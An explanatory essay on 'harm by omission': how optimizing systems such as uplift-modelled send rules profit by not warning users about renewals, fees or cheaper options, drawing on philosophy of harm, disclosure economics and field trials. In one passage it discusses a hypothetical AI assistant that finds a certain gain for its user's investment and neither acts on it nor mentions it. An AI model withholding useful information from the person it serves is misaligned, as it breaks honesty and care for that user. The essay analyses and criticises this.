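# Harm by omission: how optimizing systems profit from not warning users

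## What harm by omission means

Harm by omission is a loss that a user would have avoided if an automated system had given a warning it could have given. Companies use such systems to decide which messages customers get, which fees and prices they see, which products and advertisements come first, and what a chatbot answers. The business that runs the system (the operator) often tunes it to increase a number such as revenue or retention (the share of customers who stay). Some facts lower that number when customers learn them, such as an upcoming subscription renewal, a fee due tomorrow, or a cheaper plan.

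A video service, for example, might charge $15 a month to a subscriber who last logged in a year ago. Its database holds the date of that login, her email address and the date of her next charge, and emailing her would cost a fraction of a cent. The service doesn't email her. On the first of the month it charges her card for the thirteenth time since she last logged in, bringing the total she has paid for a service she wasn't using to $195.

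The subscriber is invented, but Netflix had a few hundred thousand like her in 2020. That May it began asking people who had watched nothing in the year since they joined, or nothing for more than two years, to confirm that they wanted to stay, and said it would cancel the accounts of those who did not answer. Cord Cutters' *Netflix says it'll help cancel your inactive account for you* reproduces the announcement, in which Netflix said these accounts belonged to under half of one percent of its members. A mistaken cancellation would do a member little harm, because anyone who came back within ten months would find their profiles and favourites intact, as Android Authority reported.

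### When silence harms

No business tells its customers everything, and most of what it leaves out harms nobody. The dormant subscriber's case is different because it combines four conditions.

Harm by omission requires the system to have the information it fails to share. A service that cannot tell whether anyone is watching has no basis for a warning. The system should count as having any information that a simple query of the operator's own records would return. Otherwise, an operator could escape the condition by never running the query.

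A single warning burdens neither the sender nor the user much. An email costs almost nothing to send, but a bank that sends an alert about every transaction teaches its customers to ignore alerts, and that harm should be counted too.

Failing to warn a user causes harm only if the user would have acted on the warning. Some dormant subscribers want to keep their accounts, for a child who visits in the summer or for a show that returns next year, so they lose nothing by not being warned. No one can tell from a single account whether the subscriber wants to keep it.

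Finally, the operator gains if the user does not act. This affects how long the problem lasts, because operators tend to fix faults that lose them money, while a fault that brings in money can remain for years without anyone having decided to keep it. The operator's gain does not change the size of the user's loss. A subscriber who never got a reminder because of a software fault loses the same $15.

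A company can harm users by omission in several ways. It can fail to remind a subscriber about a renewal, or fail to flag a fee that the user could still avoid, such as an overdraft fee that a transfer before midnight would prevent. It can also leave out a better option, such as a cheaper tariff or a higher savings rate for which the customer already qualifies. Finally, a platform can show an advertisement without warning users that its software has scored the advertiser as a probable fraud. In this last case, the user's money goes to a third party, and the platform earns only the price of the advertisement. The platform's knowledge is also less certain than a company's knowledge of a renewal date, because a fraud score is an estimate that will sometimes be wrong about an honest business.

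### The golf clubs

Calling any of this harm means taking a side in a philosophical dispute. The leading definition is the counterfactual comparative account, under which an event harms someone if and only if she would have been better off had it not occurred. This definition fits a stolen wallet or a broken leg well but has more trouble with omissions.

The standard example comes from the philosopher Ben Bradley. Batman buys golf clubs to give to Robin, who would have been happy to have them, but the Joker talks Batman into keeping them. Robin would have been better off had Batman not kept the clubs, so the account implies that Batman has harmed him. Bradley finds this implausible: "Merely failing to benefit someone does not constitute harming that person" (2012, quoted in Hanna, *Harm*, 2015). If Bradley is right, an operator that doesn't send a reminder can say that it only failed to do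 the subscriber a favour.

Hanna defends the account. It concerns events, and a non-occurrence is not obviously an event, so it does not imply that Batman does harm each time he fails to give a gift. Even if he considers giving Robin the Batmobile and decides against it, the closest alternative world (the one that differs least from ours) may be one in which he never had the idea, and Robin has no Batmobile there either. The golf clubs are different because Batman was going to hand them over, and in this case Hanna accepts the conclusion that Bradley rejects. The Joker harms Robin, if only slightly, by preventing a benefit, and he does so only through Batman's change of mind, so the change of mind harms Robin too. People resist saying so because they tend to reserve the word "harm" for conduct they think wrong.

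Justin Klocksiem tries to keep more of Bradley's intuition. In his version, Archie buys a hat for Jughead and then keeps it. Klocksiem thinks we see a harm when the better outcome was about to happen and something stopped it, and a mere failure to benefit when the better outcome would have required an intervention. Hanna replies that this depends on why Archie changed his mind. If a fashion critic put him off an otherwise firm plan, the world in which Jughead gets the hat was close after all. Klocksiem returned to the dispute in *Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account* (2022), and a reply, *Doing Harm*, raises three sets of problems for his new solution.

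Judging harm by comparison with the closest alternative world gives odd results for software. Suppose one company emailed reminders to dormant subscribers for years, then stopped when a trial showed that revenue rose without them. A second company never built a reminder. In the closest world where the first company didn't decide to stop, the emails still go out, so the decision harmed people. The second company may have made no decision to undo, and the nearest alternative may not contain a reminder either. Yet both sets of subscribers have the same unused accounts and lose the same money. A test that clears the second company because it never sent reminders is not much use for judging failures to warn.

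Even if we locate the harm in the charge, which is clearly an event, we still have to say what the service ought to have done. The subscriber agreed to the charge when she signed up, so the dispute is about whether the service should have warned her before charging her.

### Harm compared with what?

In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) make that comparison an explicit input to a definition of harm that an algorithm could use. They start with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both leave 80% of patients alive, so a system that compares only survival rates cannot choose between them. But treatment 1 kills nobody, while half of the patients treatment 2 kills, or 10% of all patients, would have lived without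 it.

Their definition captures the difference by comparing the action taken, *a*, with a default action, *ā*. For a finite list of outcomes it reads:

$$h(a,x,y)=\sum_{y^*}P(Y_{\bar a}=y^*\mid a,x,y)\,\max\{0,\;U(\bar a,x,y^*)-U(a,x,y)\}$$

Here *x* stands for the circumstances, *y* for what actually happened and *U* for how good the result is for the user. Given what happened, we calculate how likely each outcome *y\** would have been under the default action. We then add up the amounts by which the user would have done better, weighted by those probabilities. The "max" discards the outcomes in which she would have done worse. Those count separately as benefits, so good done to some patients does not cancel out harm to others.

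In the subscription example, the harm that the formula assigns to silence depends on the default action, *ā*. Suppose 70 out of every 100 dormant subscribers would cancel on receiving a reminder, each saving $15 a month, and the other 30 would keep paying. If the default is to send the reminder, silence does an expected harm of $10.50 per subscriber per month. If the default is silence, the harm is zero because the action taken and the default are the same. Richens and colleagues also propose a harm-averse objective, which subtracts the harm, multiplied by a chosen weight, from the user's utility. An operator could subtract the same penalty from revenue, but with silence as the default, the penalty for silence would be zero at any weight.

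They use this feature to handle the golf clubs example, with Alice and Bob in place of Batman and Robin. Alice owes Bob nothing, so the default is that he gets no clubs, and she does not harm him by keeping them. If Alice is instead a clerk in a golf shop and Bob has already paid for the clubs, the default is that she hands them over, so she harms him by keeping them. Likewise, a doctor who ignores guidelines and leaves a patient untreated harms the patient, because the guidelines make treatment the default, whereas a bystander with no duty of care only fails to benefit the patient.

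Richens and colleagues offer no general method for choosing the default in their definition and leave the choice to whoever asks the question. They consider this a strength, since "was the treatment effective?" also means little until one adds "compared with what?" That is reasonable, but the choice of default can decide whether an omission counts as harm. In another of their examples, an AI assistant manages Alice's investment and finds a trade, unknown to her, that is certain to earn her an extra $10. The default in that example is to leave the investment alone. An assistant that found the trade and neither made it nor mentioned it would therefore have done no harm under this definition.

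Later technical work also measures harm against a baseline. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) compares an expert who uses a support system with the same expert working alone. That comparison suits a tool that might mislead, but by this measure a tool that offered no help could never do harm. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines an AI's expected harm relative to a baseline decision, which the analyst again supplies.

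### Three candidate baselines

For commercial silence the baseline is the warning that should have been given, and there are at least three places to look for it.

One baseline is what the operator promised. If the terms of service or a help page promise an email a week before renewal, the subscriber is in the same position as Bob at the golf shop counter. This baseline is easy to check because the promise is in writing. Its defect is that the operator sets it, so a company that promises nothing can never fall short of it.

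*What a user reasonably expects.* This is closer to the doctor's case, where professional standards fix the default whether or not the doctor made a promise. It also fits Joseph Raz's view, quoted in Tahzib's *What is the explanatory role of the harm principle*, that an omission can harm a person by leaving him worse off "than he should then be", even if he is no worse off than before. But expectations follow practice. Where no service sends reminders, customers stop expecting them, so an industry can lower its own standard if all its companies keep quiet. Hanna, following Bradley, also argues against building morality into the idea of harm, since an earthquake harms people without breaching any duty. Even if Hanna is right, someone still has to decide which of the unsent messages users were owed.

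Suppose the subscriber's card expires, and the service would now make money by alerting her. It emails her that afternoon and three more times within the week. Evidently the service can detect a problem with her payments and contact her at an acceptable cost. Comparing the two situations requires no theory of what companies owe people, so the comparison can also serve as an audit test. But an operator that never writes to anyone would pass, as would one that responds to the test by cutting back on useful messages.

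Reasonable expectation is the closest of these to what people mean when they complain about an unannounced charge. The other two work better as evidence for it. A promise creates an expectation, and a customer who gets four emails about an expired card may reasonably assume that the service would also email them about a year of payments for nothing.

### Lies, half-truths and saying nothing

If the service tells the subscriber that no charge is coming and then charges her, the statement is false, and it is a lie if whoever wrote it knew that. A half-truth is a true statement that misleads because of what it leaves out, such as "Your first month is free" with no mention that the second costs $15. A pure omission is silence on a matter about which nobody has said anything misleading, and it does not always deceive.

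Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan published the best-known classification of deception in 1977. *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that they separate deception by commission, where one person causes a change in what another believes, from deception by omission, where he only allows it. They call deception positive when the victim ends up with a false belief and negative when he ends up without a true one. They identify four kinds of deception by omission.

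| What the silent party allows | Example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy | Counterpart in a paid service |
|---|---|---|
| A person acquires a false belief | You let someone believe a news story that the head of your company resigned for health reasons, knowing that mismanagement was the cause | A customer reads in an old review that the free trial ends by itself |
| A person keeps a false belief | You leave a child's belief in Santa Claus alone | A subscriber thinks that she cancelled last spring |
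| A person loses a true belief | You do not stop a distraction that makes someone forget | A subscriber forgets a renewal date that she once knew |
| A person goes on without a true belief | You do not mention a distant earthquake | A saver never hears of the bank's better rate |

Much commercial silence belongs in the last two rows, where it is disputed whether the silence counts as deception. Critics object that keeping people ignorant does not deceive them, because being ignorant differs from being mistaken. Not knowing the capital of Estonia, for example, is different from thinking it is Riga. Many philosophers also hold that deception must be intentional, which would mean that a billing program with no intentions cannot deceive, though perhaps the people who run it can. Chisholm and Feehan allow unintentional deception. Harm by omission requires only a loss that a warning would have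 prevented, not a false belief or an intention, so it can cover all four rows without settling these disputes.

Scholars also disagree about how to classify half-truths. Fallis, in *Lying and omissions*, groups them with lies of omission as deceptive omissions. Biggs (2011), writing on New Zealand contract law, argues that a half-truth is not an omission, because the missing part makes the statement itself a misrepresentation. The legal reading matters in practice because courts can deal with misleading statements more easily than with silence. Fallis adds that silence can itself communicate in the right context. For example, if a service has emailed before every renewal for five years and then stops, the subscriber will take the lack of an email to mean that nothing is due.

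### Silence and obstruction

A cancellation page that is hard to find is a form of obstruction, which differs from omission. Obstruction makes it harder for someone to act once they have decided to, while silence affects someone who has not yet thought about the matter at all. Their effects differ for a subscriber who knows everything and wants to leave, because a hidden cancellation page still delays her but a missing reminder makes no difference.

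Some designs are borderline cases. A renewal date five menus deep is technically on display, but a designer chose to bury it. Chisholm and Feehan's scheme classifies hiding a section of the newspaper so that someone will not see a story as negative deception by commission, and burying the date is similar. An investigator can photograph the menus, whereas an email that was never written leaves nothing to photograph. Removing obstacles also doesn't make up for a missing warning. Netflix members could cancel in a few clicks in 2020, but those few hundred thousand people had gone on paying.

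## Why silence can be profitable even under competition

In theory, a service that lets forgetful customers go on paying should lose them to a rival that promises to remind them. One line of economic theory concludes that silence should fail even for a seller with no rivals. If buyers assume the worst about whatever a seller leaves out, the seller does better by telling them. Economists call this unravelling.

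### How silence unravels

Suppose four banks offer otherwise identical accounts. A typical customer would pay overdraft fees of $0 a year at the first bank, $20 at the second, $40 at the third and $60 at the fourth. Customers know these four figures but not which bank has which. If all four banks keep quiet, customers expect to pay the average, $30, at any of them. The $0 bank therefore publishes its figure to win customers. The three silent banks now average $40, so the $20 bank gains by publishing too. The last two average $50, so the $40 bank also publishes. The last bank may as well stay silent, since customers can work out that its fees are $60.

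Grossman (1981) showed in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* that the same reasoning works against a monopolist, even one that will never deal with the buyer again. In his example, a seller offers boxes that hold up to 100 apples and may withhold information but may not lie. If the seller labels a box as holding at least six apples, the buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If the label is blank, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. Milgrom (1981) reached the same result in *Good News and Bad News* for a salesman on commission who can withhold facts about his product but cannot falsify them. The buyer adopts what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

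The result assumes that disclosure costs nothing and that the buyer can check it afterwards, so the seller gains nothing by lying. It also assumes that buyers know the seller has the information, notice when it is missing, and draw the right conclusion from its absence.

A renewal reminder easily meets the first two conditions, since it is cheap to send and the customer can check the date against her card statement. The other conditions are harder to meet. Milgrom's buyer has to detect any withholding, which means being able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." Someone looking at a box of apples can see that the label is blank, but a dormant subscriber sees nothing to indicate that a reminder was withheld.

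Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few of the facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones and leaves out the bad news. This does not fool the buyer, because he assumes that the unreported facts are no better than the worst one he has heard.

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran an experiment in which a sender with private information chose whether to disclose it to a receiver, who then acted. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they had not been told, unless they got repeated feedback. How much senders withheld was closely related to their stated expectations of how receivers would act, and those expectations were accurate on average.

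The unravelling can stop even when some customers reason correctly. In the four-bank example, suppose 80% of customers assume a silent bank charges the average $30, while the other 20% reason correctly. The $0 and $20 banks still publish. But if the $40 and $60 banks stay silent, the careful customers expect $50 from them and everyone else expects $30, so the average expectation is $34. The $40 bank therefore looks cheaper if it stays silent than if it publishes.

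The experiment probably overstates how well ordinary customers interpret silence, since its receivers knew the game was about disclosure. Customers also get less feedback outside the laboratory, and one who never learns that her bank was the expensive one can't use that fact to correct her next guess.

### The $80 hotel room

An honest rival could advertise a competitor's hidden fee and take its customers, so gullible customers alone do not explain why competition fails to help them. *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) gives the best-known account of why this may not happen. A shrouded attribute is a fee or product feature that the seller could easily reveal but does not. One of their examples is printer ink. They cite a finding that only 3% of printer owners claimed to know the cost of printing when they bought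 the machine. They also found that this cost was more clicks from the printer's home page on Hewlett-Packard's website than any other fact about the printer.

In their example, a room costs Hilton $100 to supply, and each guest spends another $20 during the stay on extras such as parking, phone calls and room service, which cost the hotel nothing. If no guest thinks about the extras when booking, competition pushes the advertised price of a room down to $80, and Hilton just covers its costs.

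A rival called Transparent now charges $100 for a room, includes the extras for free and advertises the full cost of a stay at Hilton. A guest who reads the advertisement can still book Hilton's $80 room, bring a mobile phone and take a taxi instead of renting a car that needs parking. If she counts the inconvenience as $10, her stay costs $90, against $100 at Transparent. Hilton's guests have learned from the advertisement to avoid the extras, but Transparent has gained no business. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing".

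In a real market, some guests already know about the extras. Suppose three-quarters are inattentive ("myopic" in Gabaix and Laibson's terms) and one-quarter are attentive. The extras then bring in an average of $15 per guest, and competition sets the room price at $85.

| Guest | Room | Extras | Cost of avoiding extras | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inattentive, at Hilton | $85 | $20 | $0 | $105 |
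| Attentive, at Hilton | $85 | $0 | $10 | $95 |
| Anyone, at Transparent | $100 | $0 | $0 | $100 |

Attentive guests pay the least because inattentive guests subsidize their rooms. Hilton has no reason to warn an inattentive guest, since a warning would cut the revenue from her stay from $105 to $85, and the room costs Hilton $100 to provide. Transparent has no reason to warn her either, because once she understands the prices she will choose Hilton.

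Hiding the charge pays only if enough guests are inattentive. A hotel that hides it collects $20, but only from them. A hotel that reveals it can charge no more than $10, because above that price guests would rather bring their own phones, but it collects the $10 from everyone. Hiding is therefore worth more when over half the guests are inattentive. In general, shrouding survives when

$$\alpha > \frac{e}{\bar p}$$

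where *α* is the inattentive share, *e* is what it costs a customer to avoid the charge, and *p̄* is the most the company can charge. The easier a charge is to avoid, the fewer inattentive customers it takes to keep it hidden. If the charge is $15 and a calendar entry worth $1 of effort would avoid it, 7% is enough.

A free trial that turns into a subscription works the same way. The free month corresponds to the cheap room, the months the customer pays for but doesn't use correspond to the extras, and a calendar reminder to cancel corresponds to the taxi. A rival could advertise that it reminds people before charging them. But a customer who learns from the ad that she might forget to cancel can set her own reminder and use the free month at her current company.

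Gabaix and Laibson were answering an argument that Carl Shapiro made in 1995. Shapiro expected a competitive manufacturer to raise the price of its equipment towards cost, cut the price of supplies, tell buyers that the total was lower and keep part of the saving. A saving is possible in the table's example too, because every attentive guest spends $10 worth of effort avoiding extras that cost nothing to provide. But to attract her, a hotel would have to beat her current total of $95, and it can't do that when the room costs $100 to provide.

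Customers do learn. Gabaix and Laibson cite Agarwal and colleagues (2005), who found that banks collect less in such fees from customers who have been with them longer. Gabaix and Laibson expect any particular fee to fade as people learn about it, but new customers arrive, old ones forget, and companies think of new fees.

Their model covers only part of harm by omission. Its guests overlook the extras when they choose a hotel, but they see the price of a phone call before they make it. The dormant subscriber doesn't see a price before each payment, because the service charges her card without asking her again. The model explains why a rival would not warn her, but it probably understates how long she could go on paying.

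### When the advertised price can fall no further

Hilton makes no profit from its silence, because competition forces it to return the $15 to guests through a lower room price. This can happen only if the advertised price can fall. *Inferior Products and Profitable Deception* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka, 2017) examines what happens when that price reaches a floor.

Floors are common. A video service can give away the first month, but if it paid people $10 to join, many would take the money and never watch anything. Heidhues and colleagues argue similarly that a credit card issuer that pays people to take its card attracts people who then use a different one. They trace the floor for American mutual funds to the law, which forbids funds to dilute existing investors' shares in favour of new ones and so rules out a discount for joining.

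Once the advertised price reaches the floor, companies keep whatever hidden revenue they cannot give away. The only way left to compete is to reveal the hidden charge and undercut it. The risk is that customers learn not only that this company is cheaper but that every company's product costs more than they thought, and some of them stop buying altogether. In the model a company prefers to stay silent if

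$$s\,(f+a-c)\;\ge\;v-u-c$$

The left side is the firm's profit from silence. It equals the firm's market share *s* times its profit per customer, which is the advertised price *f* plus the hidden charge *a* minus the cost *c* of serving that customer. The right side is the most the firm could make by revealing the charges and taking the whole market. The product is worth *v* to a customer and her best alternative is worth *u*, so an informed customer would pay at most *v − u*.

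Suppose several companies each offer an app that is free to join, has a hidden charge of $30 and costs $10 per customer to run, and an informed customer would pay at most $16 for it. A company that stays silent makes $20 on each of its own customers. A company that reveals the charges wins every customer in the market, but makes at most $6 on each. With three equal companies, silence earns each of them $6.67 per customer in the market, so all three stay silent. With four, it earns each of them only $5, so one of them reveals the charges.

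Now suppose that an informed customer would pay only $8, which is less than the app costs to run. A company that revealed the charges could not sell the app at a profit, so no company will reveal them, however many compete. Adding competitors therefore exposes hidden charges only on products that are worth their cost.

Attentive customers also help others only when the product is worth having, because they would then switch to an honest company, which gives companies a reason to be honest. If the product isn't worth having, they have already left, and their vigilance doesn't help the people who remain. A better alternative can even make things worse for those people by keeping the inferior product on sale and profitable. If a company explained the inferior product's hidden charge, customers would switch to the better product, which competition has already made unprofitable, so the company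 gains nothing by explaining it.

Heidhues and colleagues apply this to mutual funds. Most researchers think that actively managed funds serve investors worse after fees than index funds do, although some disagree. Yet the number of active funds in the United States rose from 426 in 1975 to 7,223 in 2012. Vanguard, which specializes in index funds, had an obvious reason to explain fees to the public, but in 1999, with $442 billion under management, it spent only $8 million on advertising. This fits the model, in which a company with low margins would gain little from each investor it taught.

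The fund data fit the theory but don't prove it. People may buy active funds because they like having an adviser, or because they wrongly expect higher returns. No small active fund has cut its fees and explained them to everyone, and from this Heidhues and colleagues infer that active funds must be inferior. That inference depends on their model. They admit it is unrealistic to assume that a single company can educate every customer for free. But relaxing that assumption makes silence more likely, and their main results still hold.

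### Breakage

Company accounts sometimes record revenue from customers' forgetting. When a customer loads $25 onto a coffee-shop card, the company records a liability because it owes her $25 of coffee. The liability becomes revenue as she spends the money. But some customers forget their cards, and accounting rules let the company also book as revenue the share of the money that it expects nobody to claim. Accountants call this revenue breakage.

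According to Starbucks' *Deferred Revenue* table, the company owed customers $1,751.7 million on stored-value cards and loyalty points on September 28, 2025. That is the most Starbucks could still book as breakage on those balances. The actual amount is likely to be far smaller, because balances turn over quickly. In fiscal 2024, customers added about $15.8 billion in card balances and points, and about $15.7 billion came off. The second figure combines redemptions and breakage, so it doesn't show how much customers spent and how much they left unused.

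To book breakage as revenue, a company has to estimate how many customers will never use what they paid for, so it cannot easily claim later that it had no idea customers were forgetting. The estimate only covers customers as a group. To find out which cards have been forgotten, the company would have to check when each customer last used hers.

Dormant subscriptions do not show up as breakage. A video service makes its catalogue available every month, so it records the $15 as ordinary revenue whether or not the subscriber watches anything. An outsider reading its accounts can't tell how much of that revenue comes from people who have forgotten the service.

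### Who ends up with the money

If competition returns hidden revenue to customers through lower prices, they may lose little as a group. Subscribers who don't watch help pay for everyone else's films, and inattentive hotel guests help pay for everyone else's rooms. On this view, silence moves money from inattentive customers to attentive ones, and a rule forcing companies to warn everyone would mainly raise the advertised price.

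In the hotel example, the 75 inattentive guests lose $5 each compared with a stay at Transparent, or $375 in total. The 25 attentive guests gain $5 each, or $125. The remaining $250, two-thirds of the loss, is wasted on the effort attentive guests make to avoid the extras. If that effort were equivalent to $2 per guest instead of $10, their total gain would rise to $325 and the waste would fall to $50. Gabaix and Laibson expect redistribution to matter more than waste in practice, which seems right for subscriptions, since a calendar entry takes very little effort.

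Inattentive guests are still harmed even though their losses subsidize attentive guests, because Richens and colleagues' definition counts benefits to other people separately. But the subsidy affects how we should add up the harm. If Hilton warned one inattentive guest, she would pay $95 instead of $105 and save $10. If every hotel warned every guest, the subsidy would end and everyone would pay $100. She would then save only $5, and attentive guests would pay $5 more than before. Multiplying one guest's loss by the number of guests therefore overstates what universal warnings would save them.

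The best evidence on whether customers get the hidden revenue back through lower prices would be advertised prices before and after a rule that forces companies to warn. Suppose the rule costs companies $10 per customer in hidden revenue. If they raise the advertised price by $10, competition had been returning all of that revenue to customers. If the advertised price doesn't change, the companies had been keeping it.

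Profits are a less reliable guide. Heidhues and colleagues treat unusually high profits as a "telltale sign" that the advertised price has hit its floor, and they advise regulators to look there first. But ordinary profits do not show that customers got the money back, because companies may have spent it on advertising and sales commissions to attract more inattentive customers. That spending is waste too. An investigator should therefore look at profits before marketing costs are deducted.

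A trial could test for the other kind of waste, a product that costs more to provide than it is worth. The company would tell a random group of customers the full price and count how many stayed. If few would stay even at a price that only covered costs, the service depends largely on customers who don't know what they are paying.

Economists have measured how much subscription revenue comes from inattentive customers, but judging their subsidy to other customers also requires knowing who they are. The models do not include customers' income, age or health. The subsidies may roughly even out over a lifetime if everyone forgets a subscription now and then, but not if the same people forget every time, perhaps because they are ill or overworked.

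## How an optimizing system learns not to warn

A company can stop warning customers without knowing any of this theory. It tests its messages, keeps sending the ones that raise revenue and drops the rest. Software can now make that choice for each customer separately. If a customer has forgotten a subscription, sending her nothing may bring in more revenue.

### Measuring what a message does

Suppose a video service wants to know whether sending a renewal reminder is profitable. It runs a randomized trial, because past recipients were probably chosen for a reason, such as a worry that they were about to leave, which would skew a comparison with everyone else. The service sends the reminder to most of a random sample and withholds it from the rest, who form the holdout group. A month later, it compares the share of each group that has cancelled. The difference is the reminder's average uplift,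 the change in behaviour it caused.

An average can hide customers who react in opposite ways. Uplift modelling estimates the effect for each customer from what the company knows about her, such as her price, how long she has subscribed and when she last logged in. *Predicting "Do Not Disturbs"*, a guide from a statistics-training company, sets out the steps. The company trains a model on the trial data to predict who will leave, with receipt of the message as one of the inputs. To score a new customer, it runs the model twice, once as if she had received the message and once as if she had not. The gap between the two probabilities is her estimated uplift. The company then sends the message only if

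$$\big[P(\text{stay}\mid\text{message})-P(\text{stay}\mid\text{no message})\big]\times V \;>\; c$$

where *V* is the future revenue from a customer who stays and *c* is the cost of the message. An email costs so little that the rule nearly always comes down to whether the uplift is above zero.

Companies have a respectable reason to work this way. Wei, Bencina and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Prediction to Incrementality* that a system aimed at the people most likely to respond targets many who would have acted anyway. Their system for LinkedIn's marketing messages instead scores members by uplift, the predicted effect of a message, and can withhold the message when that effect is negative. In an eight-week trial against LinkedIn's existing system, it raised the company's measure of long-term value by 7.2% (95% confidence interval 0.3% to 14.1%). The trial tested the whole system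 at once, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from withholding messages.

### Sleeping dogs

Marketers sort customers into four types by what they would do with and without a message.

| | Would stay if left alone | Would leave if left alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Stays if contacted** | Sure thing | Persuadable |
| **Leaves if contacted** | Sleeping dog | Lost cause |

Messages change nothing for customers who would stay anyway ("sure things") or leave anyway ("lost causes"). A message to a "sleeping dog", who would stay if left alone, loses the company a customer, so the standard advice is to send none. *Predicting "Do Not Disturbs"* retells a story from Eric Siegel's book *Predictive Analytics* about Telenor, a Norwegian telecom company whose managers gradually discovered that some of their retention campaigns were driving customers away. The guide's examples of sleeping dogs include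 an inattentive customer who would have let an automatic renewal go through.

Other industry material is just as direct. Dataiku, a software company, says in a sample project for telecom operators that sleeping dogs are people who "had forgotten they are paying a subscription" or who hate marketing. *Better Retention with Uplift Modelling* (2019), a brochure for uplift software from Stochastic Solutions, gives the example of a phone company that offers a customer a free handset if she extends her contract. She replies, "You mean I'm out of contract? That's great, can I cancel right now?"

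Dataiku's description covers both customers who hate marketing and customers who have forgotten that they are paying. Silence suits the first group, but it is harm by omission for the second, because they would have stopped paying had they known. Both groups leave when contacted, so both have negative uplift and the send rule treats them the same way. To tell them apart, the company would need information the rule does not use, such as whether the customers who left had used the service recently.

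It is hard to say how common sleeping dogs are. Stochastic Solutions says typical retention campaigns backfire for about 30% of customers, but it sells the remedy and gives no data. In *A churn prediction dataset from the telecom sector*, Verhelst, Mercier and colleagues (2023) studied three campaigns at Orange Belgium in which a call centre was to contact about three-quarters of 11,896 customers who seemed likely to leave. Within two months, 3.4% of the customers assigned to be called had left, compared with 3.6% of the holdout group. The researchers estimate that 3.5% of the customers were persuadable and 3.2% were sleeping dogs, so the calls would have driven away almost as many people as they saved.

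That estimate is weaker than it looks. Nobody can observe what the same customer would do both with and without a call, so Verhelst and colleagues predict a probability for each case and multiply the two as if they were independent. Their customer data barely predicted who would leave, and multiplying the two overall leaving rates gives nearly the same figures. The trial results are equally consistent with the calls saving 0.2% of customers and driving nobody away. Uplift models also did no better on these data than ordinary predictions of who would leave, which suggests that a company with small trials and weak effects may never learn which customers not to call.

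Sleeping dogs, customers who leave because a company contacted them, probably exist only where customers have a contract. *Who Let the Dogs Out?* (Seidel, Beyer and colleagues, 2024) found a negligible number in data from a fashion brand, where a shopper who dislikes an email has no regular payment to cancel.

### The $160,000 reminder

Suppose the video service runs its trial, and a subscriber who stays is worth $80 in future payments. The reminder lowers cancellations among active users from 3% to 2.8%, perhaps because it mentions some new shows. The service gains 0.2% of $80, or $0.16 per user. The reminder raises cancellations among 20,000 dormant users from 2% to 12%, so the service loses 10% of $80, or $8 per user.

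The send rule therefore reminds the active users and skips the dormant ones, so the service keeps $160,000 that 2,000 people would have stopped paying. Nobody at the service has to intend this or even know that the dormant group exists. The staff see a list of recipients and a rise in revenue. The model needs no field labelled "dormant", because the date of the last login separates the two groups well enough.

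The other 18,000 dormant users lose nothing by not being reminded. If the reminder persuades none of them to stay, 400 would have cancelled and 17,600 would have kept paying whether or not they received it. The model can't identify which dormant users belong to the 2,000. It only predicts that each dormant user has a high chance of leaving once reminded.

The service's ability to treat customers differently matters here. Suppose the 20,000 dormant users make up 0.5% of all subscribers, a little more than the share Netflix reported in 2020. The service then has 3.98 million active users, and reminding them is worth $636,800. If it had to send the reminder to everyone or to no one, it would send it to everyone and still gain $476,800. The dormant users would then be warned by a message meant for the active ones. Uplift modelling lets the service exclude the dormant users, the one group that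 needs the reminder, and collect the full $636,800.

With fewer than one million active users, however, the service loses more on dormant users than it gains on everyone else, and a simple comparison of averages would be enough to lead it to drop the reminder altogether.

### When good advice drove customers away

The clearest field evidence that helpful information can drive away a company's customers comes from a South American mobile operator, the second largest of three in its market. Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher (2016) worked with the operator for *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations*. Its customers bought a fixed amount of credit each month with a bonus, but got no bonus on any further credit. They could change plans or leave at the end of any month.

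The trial covered 64,147 customers who were on plans too small for them. On average, their plan cost about $37 a month and they spent about $113 in total. Each customer would have paid a higher fixed fee but a lower total bill in each of the previous three months on at least one of the company's two largest plans, which cost $47 and $63. The company phoned 54,089 of these customers, recommended the larger plans and offered $15 of extra credit a month for three months to anyone who switched. It did not call the other 10,058.

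Managers hoped that customers on better plans would be less likely to leave. Within three months, 10.0% of the phoned customers had left, against 6.4% of the others. Because the calls were assigned at random, they must have caused the difference. At least 3.6% of the phoned group, or about 1,950 people, were therefore sleeping dogs, customers who left because they were called. Among customers who stayed, spending fell by the same $4.40 a month in both groups, but the extra departures cost the company about $3.60 more a month per phoned customer.

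Ascarza and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the call broke the customers' inertia. People who had never thought about changing plans learned that it was easy, and some then looked at other companies too. In support, 8.2% of those who turned down the offer later changed plans without the extra credit, compared with 6.5% of the customers who got no call. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the kinds of customers who tended to refuse.

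Their second explanation is that the calls drew customers' attention to their past use and bills. The calls had more effect on customers who already had reasons to leave. They raised departures by 4.8 percentage points among customers whose spending varied a lot from month to month, compared with 2.7 points among steadier customers. The increase was 4.6 points among customers whose spending had been falling, compared with 2.4 points among those whose spending had been rising.

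Annoyance is a third possibility, and Ascarza and colleagues accept that irritation or distrust may have played a part. They checked another campaign, in which the same company texted different customers offering a discounted phone in return for an 18-month contract. Of those who declined, 0.54% left, compared with 0.41% of a holdout group, a difference that could be chance. But a text is easier to ignore than a sales call, so this check doesn't rule out annoyance.

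Nearly all of the roughly 5,400 phoned customers who left had rejected the advice. Only 828 people accepted it, and about 50 of them left. The trial therefore measures the company's losses from calling better than it measures customers' losses from not being called. Ascarza and colleagues could not see whether those who left joined a rival or paid less there. Some may have left a company whose larger plan would have served them well. The calls also recommended a higher monthly fee. Ascarza and colleagues expect advice to move to a smaller plan to have a similar effect, but they did not test it.

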